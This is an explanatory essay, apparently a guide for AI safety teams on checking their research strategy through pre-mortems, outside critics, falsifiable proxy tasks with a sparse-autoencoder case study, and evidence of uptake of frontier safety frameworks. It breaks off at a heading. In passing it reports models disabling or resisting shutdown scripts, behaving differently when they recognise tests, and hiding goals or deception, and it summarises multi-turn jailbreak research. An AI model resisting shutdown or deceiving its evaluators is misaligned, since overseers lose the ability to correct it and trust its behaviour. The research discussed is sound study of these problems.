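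One person regretted not moving into interpretability research fast enough and was already trying to correct that. Another wished they had put everything into campaigning for a worldwide halt to developing human-level AI. The user who asked the question was spending about 10% of their time on AI safety and thought it should have been their life's work. Each of them wished there had been more of something they already believed in.

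The wording encouraged this, because saying the work "wasn't enough" suggests that there should have been more of it. None of these answers suggests that safety research had helped GPT-8 arrive sooner, although critics of the work on human feedback were making that argument. The question also specified the cause of death, so nobody could answer that the community had prepared for the wrong danger.

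The thread still produced one valuable disagreement. Another participant argued that if AI could kill everyone within three years, no feasible amount of extra interpretability research would prevent it. They preferred to limit the damage that early dangerous systems could do, for example by securing hazardous technologies, setting traps for such systems and preparing to shut down large cloud computing services quickly. Interpretability researchers running a pre-mortem on their own would have been less likely to hear this argument, because it implies that they should work on something else.

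A team can partly correct for its shared beliefs by running a round of the pre-mortem on them. Before the meeting, each member privately writes down two things the whole team believes about AI risk. The leader picks the belief that appears most often and announces that it turned out to be false. For the team in the example, the leader would say, "It is June 2028, and release dates turned out not to matter." The members can then explain how that happened and what the project should have been. This works only for beliefs that the team can recognise as beliefs, so the team also needs outside critics who don't share them.

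## Getting the theory of change attacked by people who doubt it

The next check is to give the written theory of change to people who think it is wrong, often called a red team. This takes about a month, including a few days of each critic's time, and is most useful before the project team makes commitments it can't easily reverse.

### Choosing the critics and their terms

Colleagues know the details of a project and may know what AI companies are doing in private, but they often share the team's beliefs and report to the same boss. Outsiders are freer to say that the project is pointless, but they may misunderstand it. A team can use both kinds of critic. The team planning to test whether AI agents can attack power companies might ask a security tester who has worked for such companies and a policy researcher who has argued publicly that the main danger comes from models that AI companies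 use internally.

The critics should already disagree with the plan. To find them, the team can ask who has turned down a job on similar work, declined to fund it or written against it. If the team can't find anyone, it can assign someone to argue against the plan, though this seems to work less well than using a critic who really disagrees.

Critics need to see the written theory of change, the assumptions it depends on, the budget and any bad results. A grant proposal is a poor substitute because its purpose is to persuade. The person who answers the critics should have the power to change the plan, or the criticism may get a reply but change nothing.

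Publishing everything puts pressure on the team to answer, but it can make critics more cautious and the team more defensive. A reasonable compromise is for critics to write privately and the team to publish unresolved disputes, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

### Turning objections into disputed claims

The procedure should end in a list of disputed claims, each with an observation that would help settle it:

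1. The team numbers its load-bearing assumptions, sends the documents to two or three critics and pays them a fixed fee in advance.
2. Each critic, working alone, attacks no more than three assumptions and says what the team should do instead.
3. A team member restates each objection until the critic agrees with the wording.
4. The person in charge accepts the objection and changes the plan, disputes it, or explains why the plan would work even if the critic were right.
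5. For each disputed claim, both sides look for an observation they expect to turn out differently. They write down their probabilities and set a date.
6. The team writes down what it will do in either case and sends a copy to its funder.

With a limit of three objections, the team can't answer ten minor ones and skip the serious one. Asking the critic for an alternative shows whether they object to this project or to the whole field.

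For the power company project, the list might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Disputed claim | Observation | Team's probability | Critic's probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released models are the main danger | At least 3 of the next 10 publicly reported AI break-ins involve unreleased models | 20% | 60% | 30 June 2027 |
| A high score would hold back a release | One of the two companies publishes a score that would do so | 70% | 20% | 31 March 2027 |
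| The tasks resemble real attacks | The model with the best score also gets furthest into a replica of a power company's network | 75% | 40% | 30 September 2027 |

The further apart the two sides' probabilities for an observation are, the more it should change a funder's mind. Suppose the critic thinks it three times as likely as the team does that at least three of the ten break-ins will involve unreleased models. If at least three do, a funder who began undecided should become 75% confident that the critic is right. If fewer do, that confidence should fall to 33%. If both sides give almost the same probability, they need a different observation.

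Sometimes they won't find one, because they disagree about values or about events many years away. The team should then record the claim as a bet, so that nobody later thinks the review confirmed it.

### Evidence on assigned critics and structured analysis

A devil's advocate argues against a plan because they were assigned to. Having such a critic seems better than having none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions when they received an expert's plan with a devil's advocate's critique than when they received only the plan.

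Real disagreement seems to work better still. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with three people who argued from scripts. Two agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups the third argued for high compensation, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases, so any difference in participants' thinking had to come from whether they believed the dissent was real.

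*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In the paper's own experiment, which measured the number and quality of solutions people produced, real dissent did better than three versions of devil's advocacy, including one in which the advocate was known to believe the assigned position. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. These experiments used short discussions among people with little at stake, so they are only moderate evidence about reviewing a research strategy, but finding a real dissenter takes little more effort than assigning someone to play one.

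After the failures over Iraqi weapons, American intelligence agencies tried to make criticism more systematic by training many analysts in structured techniques for questioning their own conclusions. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether these techniques worked. The few existing experiments had mixed results. In one of a pair of experiments, structured hypothesis testing made analysts markedly more accurate, but in the other it had little effect.

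The three researchers from the think tank RAND also read 63 intelligence papers. They judged that the minority written with structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than the rest. They did not measure whether those papers were more accurate, and the analysts who chose the techniques may have been more careful anyway.

One paper had two teams argue for different political outcomes in a foreign country. Artner and colleagues criticized it for not saying whether the analysts really disagreed and for not listing signs that would show which outcome was becoming more likely. A safety team's review can fail in the same two ways.

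*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a more direct test. In analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list every hypothesis, compare each with every piece of evidence, and choose the one with the least evidence against it. The researchers randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use the technique or work as they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him.

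The technique made no detectable difference to accuracy. Of those who used it, 36% chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of the others. With so few analysts, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of 20 points. But the technique also showed signs of doing harm. Only 12% of the analysts using it considered the tribes' sizes, compared with 52% of the others. Those using it also scored the evidence less consistently, and only 5 of the 25 followed its central rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis.

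The puzzle was much simpler than a dispute about AI strategy, but safety teams can make the same mistake. A team may weigh every argument about its own tests and forget to ask how often similar tests have changed a company's decision. Critics should give that rate before they discuss the details.

### The 2023 critique of interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, attacked one of the most popular areas of AI safety research. The author was a real dissenter, who had taught interpretability and steered many students towards it before having doubts. The post's starting point was a list by the researcher Neel Nanda of 20 ways in which interpretability might reduce risk. Its main objections were:

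- Other methods are better for almost every purpose. To find out whether a model is deceptive, for example, researchers would do better to prompt it and watch what it does.
- Researchers are far from being able to detect deception inside a model, and a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when they look.
- Listing every feature inside a model would not show that it is safe. A feature that responds to guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun.
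- Interpretability explains surprises after they happen but does not predict what future models will do.
- It may do harm by giving people false confidence or by helping companies build more capable models.
- Too many newcomers choose it. At one training programme in 2023, all but 2 of 16 final projects were on interpretability.

Commenters on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disagreed with it for different reasons. Richard Ngo argued, as he later did against Google DeepMind, that nobody can foresee the uses of a major discovery. He also objected to the form of the criticism, because "I don't see how this would help" is true of any technique that nobody has invented yet. The author replied that this defence would protect any research. Both had a point, but neither named an observation that would change their mind. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were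 probably choosing interpretability.

Ryan Greenblatt came closest to proposing a test. He thought that attempts to explain a model from its smallest parts upwards would have to meet a very ambitious standard to be useful: researchers should be able to pick a part of the model at random and explain it almost completely. He estimated that a full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would run to at least 100 million words. Existing explanations fell far short of this standard, even though researchers had chosen the easiest parts to explain. Anyone could check progress towards it every year.

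Abram Demski replied that unimpressive results so far were a reason to do better work, not evidence that the goal was wrong. The post had quoted a researcher on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability. That researcher replied that the alternatives were even harder. The post recommended instead reading the reasoning that models write out, but a deceptive model need not write down its plans.

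Rohin Shah noticed that several of the objections applied to almost any method for building aligned models. He suggested that if the author wanted a very long pause in AI development, the post should have argued against alignment research in general. The author partly agreed, saying that most alignment work seemed less important than governance work and that interpretability had been a conveniently narrow target. The main dispute was therefore over whether governance work matters more than alignment work, but most of the very long post was about something else. Asking the critic at the start what researchers should do instead, and why, might have revealed this sooner.

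In a later review posted under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the author conceded that some claims were wrong and that interpretability now looked more feasible. The table combines the author's verdicts with later evidence.

| Objection | Later evidence | How it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Other methods are better | The author still knew of no exception on a realistic task. Then the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit used the model's internals to investigate a question that its behaviour could not answer | Mostly right at first, now too strong |
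| Detecting deception is out of reach | The first major demonstrations of deception came from watching behaviour, but simple probes of internal activity later caught hidden behaviour that researchers had planted | Right about which would come first, too pessimistic about the rest |
| Listing features can't show safety | Sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activity into features, worked better than the author expected but missed much of what models do | Unresolved |
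| It doesn't predict future models | The author knew of no reliable prediction | Held up at the time of the review |
| It helps companies build stronger models | The author saw no significant boost | Probably wrong so far |
| Too many newcomers choose it | Several training programmes broadened their courses | Largely accepted |

The author personally graded most of these claims, which is a reason for caution, although the author's admission of errors makes the grades more credible. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is also hard to judge. Some of its patterns came from comparing pairs of sentences, and the post had called a similar technique promising but doubted that it counted as interpretability. A supporter and a critic could each say the audit supported their view unless they had agreed beforehand what would count as support.

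The most useful part of the critique was its prediction that if a company announced it had found deception in a model, the discovery would probably have come from ordinary prompting. It was much easier to test this prediction against events than to test the complaint that the field had no clear end goal.

### A critique of research on attacking AI models

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that the many conference papers on red teaming do not, as a whole, address the right problems. The paper uses "red teaming" to mean attacking an AI model to find its faults, usually by getting it to answer requests it should refuse.

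Their main complaint is that researchers test models against abstract ideas of harm, even though the risk depends on the product. A violent scene may be fine in a tool for novelists and unacceptable in a maths tutor for children. They recommend testing each product against a clear statement of what it should and shouldn't do.

They also think many studies are designed around the wrong attacker. Much of the work looks for a single message that defeats a model's safeguards, but real users can spread an attack over a long conversation, and models trained to resist single messages remain highly vulnerable to this. Other studies allow the attacker unlimited attempts, although a company could ban the account. Others give the attacker a full copy of the model, but such an attacker could simply retrain it to remove the safeguards. The researchers therefore want more work on whole systems, including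 the monitoring and bans used alongside a model.

These reasons are specific enough for a research team to act on. But Wang and colleagues do not count how many papers have each fault, so they give little evidence about how common the problem is. All five work at Scale AI, which sells testing services to AI developers. They know how companies use models, but they have a stake in research that resembles their employer's work.

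A team that disagreed could propose trying 20 published attacks on a working product whose operator bans suspicious accounts. If most of the attacks still succeeded, research on the model alone would be more relevant than the critique suggests. If the operator stopped nearly all of them, the team should probably change its project.

### Why criticism often changes little

Teams can easily ignore their critics. The 2023 post asked Google DeepMind and OpenAI for a written plan of what they expected their interpretability work to achieve. Shah gave a thoughtful answer but said he couldn't speak for Google DeepMind. The company's interpretability team did later recommend more planning of this kind, but probably more because of its own disappointing results with sparse autoencoders than because of the post. A funder can make criticism harder to ignore by withholding the next payment until the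 team has answered in writing.

A second difficulty is that some criticisms apply about equally to every alignment project, so they can't help a funder choose between two of them. For example, Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that human values give no fixed target for alignment, that nobody can guarantee a system will meet such a target in every situation, and that aligned systems could still harm society through their interactions. These arguments may be a good reason to spend more on institutions, which Großmann recommends alongside technical work.

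The existence of a serious objection, like the reasons for failure in a pre-mortem, should hardly change anyone's mind. It means more if two critics with different views of AI risk independently attack the same assumption and the team has no good answer. If this happened with 40% of misdirected projects and 15% of sound ones, it would raise the probability of misdirection from 20% to 40%, which is enough to justify testing that assumption before doing anything else.

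In a small field, a reviewer may also apply next year for a grant from the project's funder or a job with the team. Reviewers in that position can protect their careers by raising only minor faults, and the funder may mistake a mild review for agreement. Paying reviewers a fixed fee in advance helps a little. Hiring someone whose career lies elsewhere, such as a security engineer or a former regulator, helps more, although that person will need longer to understand the project.

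Finally, outsiders lack private information. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples the company had left out of its public report, so a critic with only the public version would have been too generous. Critics can also be too harsh, because they have to guess at unwritten plans. The 2023 post admitted that nobody supported some of the ideas it criticised.

A team may be right that its critics would change their minds if they knew what it knows, but it could give this answer to any objection. The team should show that information to at least one critic who has agreed to keep it confidential. If it can't, it should leave the claim on the disputed list and give the funder a date by which it expects to have evidence it can share.

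## Setting tests that a research line can fail

A team and its critics can argue for years about whether a method will be useful. To settle the matter sooner, the team can pick a task that the method ought to help with, decide what result would count as failure, and run the test before committing more resources to the method. Writing the test down takes a day or two, and running it takes between two weeks and a few months.

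### Picking a task and a time limit

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a procedure for this in December 2025, in the post that prompted Richard Ngo's objection about Newton and Darwin. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but the progress it and others were making towards that goal had disappointed it. It now recommends the following steps:

1. Choose a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls a North Star. An example is stopping models from acting differently when they recognise a test.
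2. Choose a proxy task, meaning a task that researchers can measure today and that stands in for a goal they can't yet test. Here, they could take a current model that behaves better in tests and try to remove the difference.
3. Ask whether success on the proxy task would really convince you that you were closer to the goal. If it wouldn't, choose another task.
4. Try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the reasoning that the model writes out. Develop something new only if these baselines fail.
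5. Set a time limit, often two weeks. At the end, discuss the result with someone outside the project, and allow one extension at most, also with a time limit.

Step 3 amounts to estimating a likelihood ratio. Suppose a team wants to find hidden goals in future models, and its proxy task is to find a goal that another group has trained into a current model. If a method that would work on future models has an 80% chance of passing, and one that wouldn't has a 40% chance, a pass doubles the odds that the method would work. If the chances are 90% and 85%, a pass barely changes the odds, and the team needs a harder task.

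Simple baselines can make an elaborate project unnecessary. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they did not need to study its internal activity. This explanation may not cover every model, since another group found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

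Researchers who start from curiosity can instead choose the task at the end of their two weeks. They should then make a prediction about the model's behaviour, such as "changing this pattern will make the model blackmail people more often." A successful prediction is much stronger evidence than a pattern that merely looks meaningful to the people who found it.

### What sparse autoencoders do

The team's main example of work without such tests is its own 2024 research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). At each step, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, called activations, few of which correspond to a single idea. Many researchers think a model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a particular mixture of the numbers.

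An SAE is a small neural network that tries to find these directions. Its encoder turns the list of activations, x, into a much longer list, z, in which almost every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, usually called a feature, and b is a constant. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

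The squared term penalises reconstruction errors, the other term penalises using many features at once, and λ balances the two. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, an SAE might turn 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature and label it, for example as "legal terminology."

If sparse autoencoders worked perfectly, researchers could see what a model was representing at any moment. During 2024 much of the field therefore competed to reduce the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. *SAEBench* (2025), which introduces a broader set of tests, attributes this focus partly to how narrow the other available evaluations were, and says the limits of the approach were already known.

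Nobody knew how small the error had to be for SAEs to be useful. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent news, but nobody realistically expected one. An SAE that improved from explaining 75% of the variation in activations to 80% might still leave out the one concept a safety team needed. Scores were about equally likely to improve whether or not SAEs were going to be useful, so a year of better scores gave the team little reason to continue or to stop.

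### The test for harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same Google DeepMind team, reported a test that SAEs could fail. They tried to detect users who wanted help with something harmful, including those who disguised the request with a jailbreak (wording that gets around a model's safeguards). They chose this task because they could score it objectively, other people cared about it, and they expected SAEs to have an advantage.

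The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples. Because the probe uses every activation, it might learn accidental patterns in those examples. Smith and colleagues predicted that a probe using only a few SAE features would avoid this and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

The probes' training set had 4,046 prompts, including four kinds of jailbreak and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two new jailbreaks and two new kinds of harmless request that looked harmful.

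They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, SAE probes did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of the prediction. The researchers then trained the SAEs further on chat conversations, in case the originals had missed concepts that matter in chats, but the extra training closed only about half the gap.

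Part of the problem was that the SAEs were losing information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts than one trained on the original activations, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The test was not entirely fair to SAEs. Before the comparison, the researchers had used SAE features to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They corrected this, which probably helped the linear probe too. The linear probe was also almost perfect, so an SAE could at best have tied with it.

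Smith and colleagues also became less sure that even a perfect SAE would have won. Harmful intent may be a blend of many concepts, in which case no small set of features would capture it. Before running a test, a team should ask whether an ideal version of its method would pass. If it might not, a failure is weak evidence against the method.

For this reason, the researchers did not think their result alone justified a change of direction. But other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when using SAEs to classify text, remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour. Suppose each of these four failures was 1.5 times as likely if SAEs never become a major advance as if they do. If the failures were independent, together they would multiply the odds that SAEs never become a major advance by about 5, raising a probability of 50% to 84%. But two of the studies shared researchers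 and used SAEs from the same Google DeepMind collection, so the failures were not fully independent and the true shift should be smaller.

The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool, and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on SAEs' main faults. In its December post, it judged that it had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster in 2024 with proxy tasks. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), doubts that he learned much in the first half of 2024.

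These judgements are made in hindsight, and an early failure might only have persuaded the team to build better SAEs. Still, the harmful-intent test started from SAEs the team had already trained, so it took little effort compared with a year of work on the method.

### Better baselines, including random ones

One of the parallel studies shows how much a result can depend on the baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. It tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would help someone who tries every method on practice data and uses whichever does best. This person would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and their average score on new data would have been slightly lower than without them. SAE probes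 also did not help when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

Choosing the method on practice data matters because some SAEs would have won by luck if the researchers had tried many and reported whichever scored best on the final test.

At first, the SAE probes read only the last token (a word or part of a word) of each prompt, and they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers let the probes use the whole prompt, that figure rose to 19.6%, but the baselines were still reading only the last token. Once the baselines could use the whole prompt too, the figure fell to 8.7%. A team that had stopped at 19.6% could have published a positive result and spent another year on this line of research.

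Kantamneni and colleagues also found a reason for the poor results on unfamiliar data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, its score fell to 0.64, so the feature seemed to track the English words more than the idea.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the right features. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, where some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variation, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones.

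The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active, recovered 43%. In a simpler setting where all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none. The 9% recovery rate therefore doesn't describe every SAE. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, and a safety team may care most about rare ones, such as signs of deception.

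The same researchers then trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with versions in which they had fixed some parts at or near random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for how readable their features were, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On classifying text, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On changing one fact in a model, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

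This counts against the tests more than against SAEs. The strongest restricted version could still move each direction up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn. With completely fixed directions, the score for changing facts was only 0.57–0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

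### The case for continuing

The best defence of SAEs is that these tests measured the wrong use. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, argues that the negative results concern concepts researchers had already chosen. Training a linear probe for harmful intent requires labelled examples of it, whereas an SAE needs no labels and so might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

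Google DeepMind largely agrees. While studying why models make up facts, researchers working with its team found features that were active when a model recognised a person or thing. By changing these features, they could make the model invent an answer or claim not to know one. Researchers elsewhere have used SAEs to help find a goal that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model.

This defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up part of the original hope. The team says it would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract idea such as "this is a test," but it notes that the best method in the Sonnet 4.5 audit came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Discovery needs baselines too. In the hidden-goal exercise, researchers had access to training data that included obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted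 to a sophisticated search for them. Kantamneni and colleagues found accidental patterns in their datasets with SAEs and later found the same patterns with ordinary probes, though the SAEs made the work easier.

Another defence is that the method is young. agarriga's blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the loss of interest an overcorrection and lists possible improvements, such as using earlier words in a text to decide which features should be active. Any of these might work, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in classifying text. Anyone who argues that the next design will do better should say on which task and by how much.

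Some comparisons were also poorly matched. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found that they differed in goals, baselines and the information given to each method. In one test of controlling which language a model answers in, a simple method scored 84.5 and an SAE scored 42.3, but the two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the difference in layers may explain part of the gap. The review recommends starting with a well-tuned probe if the target is known, and considering an SAE when a reusable set of features would help with discovery or many different questions. This is close to Google DeepMind's conclusion and seems the best reading of the evidence so far.

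*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao of OpenAI, defends the larger goal of fully understanding neural networks. It argues that such understanding is more likely to carry over to very different future models, and that researchers can already measure progress towards it. For example, they can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations of its features, then check whether the model still works.

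Gao says that the strongest measures currently give every method a score of zero. These scores accurately reflect how much progress is still needed, but they can't show which method is closer to succeeding. Gao therefore proposes moving gradually from weaker measures to stronger ones. A team following this advice would need to state in advance which measure it expects to pass, and when.

### How a proxy task goes wrong

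People who try hard to raise a score often manage it without getting closer to the goal. Smith and colleagues describe how this could happen with readability. An SAE could have thousands of features that each detect one pair of words, plus a small group of unreadable features that account for nearly all of the reconstruction. Its average readability would be excellent because most features are easy to label. The researchers therefore recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

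A measure can also be faulty from the start. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six SAEBench measures. At some settings, two of them gave SAEs worse scores the longer they trained. Chanin also trained four similar SAE variants from three random starting points each. On several measures, a different variant won from each starting point, so a team that ran the comparison once might have spent months developing a variant that won by chance.

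Chanin's checks suit most proxy tasks. A team can run the task on an untrained or random version of its method, which should do badly. It can repeat the test unchanged to see how much the score varies by chance. If possible, it can also try an artificial case with a known answer.

Even a sound proxy may fail on stronger models. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now." The detector could pass every test on today's models and still miss a model that deceives strategically. Similarly, a probe that passes the harmful-intent test, which concerned what users wanted, may still miss a model hiding its own intentions.

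Using a method can also weaken it. One commenter on Gao's essay pointed out that if developers act on what they see inside a model, they create an incentive for its internal activity to become harder to read. To guard against this, a team can hold back one test while developing the method. Google DeepMind usually recommends waiting if even the best available proxy is very poor. Its example is detecting deception in future models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

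### A stopping rule for sparse autoencoders

A team should write its stopping rule before it sees any results, because afterwards it can nearly always think of another reasonable-sounding improvement to try. The rule should also state how much of the work would stop after a failure, since a method can fail at one use and succeed at another.

Suppose a research line has a 20% chance of being misdirected, and that a misdirected line has an 80% chance of failing the test while a sound one has a 30% chance. A failure would raise the probability of misdirection to 40%, and a pass would lower it to about 7%. A 40% probability is usually enough to justify a decision to stop expanding the work and move some of the staff to other projects, but not to ban the method.

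The rule below is one that a team could have written at the start of 2024. The thresholds are invented.

| What to write down | Entry for sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|
| Stepping-stone goal | Find out what a model is hiding when its answers don't reveal it |
| Proxy task for known concepts | Detect 50 chosen concepts, including harmful intent, in unfamiliar kinds of text |
| Proxy task for discovery | Find the goals that another group has trained into ten models |
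| Baselines | Linear probes for known concepts; questioning the model and searching its training data for discovery |
| Would a perfect SAE pass? | Probably, for concepts that need few features; harmful intent may need many, so it can't be the only one |
| Pass | Beats the best baseline on at least 10 of the 50 concepts; finds at least 3 more goals than the baselines |
| Time limit | Three months, with a review every two weeks |
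| Extension | One, of six weeks, if a specific fix has already closed most of the gap |
| If SAEs fail on known concepts | Use probes for these, and stop work whose only aim is lower reconstruction error |
| If SAEs also fail at discovery | Stop developing SAEs and move the staff to another project |
| Who decides | A research lead who has not worked on SAEs |
| Reason to restart | A new design passes on concepts and models that its developers have not seen |

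Sensible thresholds are easy to choose once the results are known, but the published evidence would probably have led to a clear decision on known concepts. The rule required SAEs to win on 20% of concepts, and Kantamneni and colleagues found a success rate of 8.7% against fair baselines. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap on harmful intent, so the team would not have earned its extension. The discovery test would still have been worth running, with a few people instead of most of the team.

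## Reading uptake by AI companies and governments

A method can pass all its developers' tests and still go unused outside their laboratory. After publishing, a team can check for uptake, meaning use of its work by AI companies or governments. This takes a day or two of reading company reports, policies and laws, plus a few emails to people who might know more. Uptake is easy to report to a funder, so teams are tempted to count every mention as a success. How informative uptake is depends largely on what the company or government gave up to use the work.

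### Five levels of uptake

| Level | What the adopter did | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Mentioned the work | The citation, in a passage that relies on the work |
| Tried | Ran it at least once | A published result, or an engineer who can describe what happened |
| Used routinely | Made it part of normal practice | Company reports on several successive models that describe its use |
| Changed a decision | Did something it would not otherwise have done | A record of the plan before and after, or a decision-maker's account of both |
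| Kept when costly | Continued although it delayed a release, lost sales or tied up scarce staff | A known cost, and proof that the adopter still uses the work after paying it |

A team should claim no higher level of uptake than it can support with a document or a named witness. If a company writes that its approach "draws on" a piece of research, that counts only as a citation.

Suppose 80% of projects are useful, and companies adopt 60% of useful work and 40% of useless work. Adoption then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of usefulness, so finding that a company adopted a project raises the probability that it is useful only from 80% to 86%. Now suppose companies keep 20% of useful work and 4% of useless work once it becomes costly. Keeping a project then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability from 80% to 95%.

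Finding no costly adoption lowers the probability only to 77%, because most useful work is never adopted at high cost either. The percentages are invented, but the two ratios differ for a real reason. A company might accept a cheap measure for many reasons, but it will usually pay for an expensive one only if somebody with authority thinks it works or a law requires it.

### How frontier safety frameworks spread

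Frontier safety frameworks are probably the most widely adopted idea to come out of AI safety policy work. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the proposal when the organisation was still called ARC Evals. It listed five components of a good policy:

- Limits: which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to continue.
- Protections: what the developer needs in place to contain the risks.
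- Evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs.
- Response: whether it will pause if its protections fall short.
- Accountability: how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

METR hoped that these policies would halt development when tests found dangers a company could not contain. It also hoped they would give the world practice for later regulation, since it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It thought that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months, that outsiders would then criticise the policies, and that regulators could eventually draw on the ones that had worked.

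METR also described how the plan could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while careless ones rushed ahead. It proposed a clause letting a developer continue scaling in that situation, provided it told its staff, its board and the government that doing so was no longer safe.

Anthropic, which had worked with METR on the idea, published the first such policy a week before METR's post. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks, within a few months according to Anthropic. At that point, the evidence suggested that METR's short-term forecast was right and that companies found the idea acceptable. It deserved a likelihood ratio nearer 1.5 than 5, though, because no company had yet reached a threshold that would require it to give up much.

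More companies adopted such policies after the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies. The companies' decisions were not independent. The British government had been urging companies to adopt such policies since 2023, and many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's. The twelve adoptions are therefore little stronger as evidence that the idea is useful than two or three independent ones would be. Treating them all as independent would mean multiplying twelve ratios of 1.5, which gives about 130 and would wrongly suggest near proof.

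The copies were also weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

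*Have we already lost?*, whose author worked on METR's proposal, ranks the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies next after Anthropic's but considers them substantially less strict about when a company may continue deployment. Many other companies' policies never mention ending a deployment, and the author thought xAI had plausibly broken its own policy by early 2026. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues for the claim in its title, even though OpenAI's policy is one of the better ones.

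Outsiders could seldom check what companies did in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found few external assessments of whether developers complied with their frameworks, and no standardised audits. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, but for most of them there was little public evidence that the framework had ever changed a decision.

### Anthropic loosens its own policy

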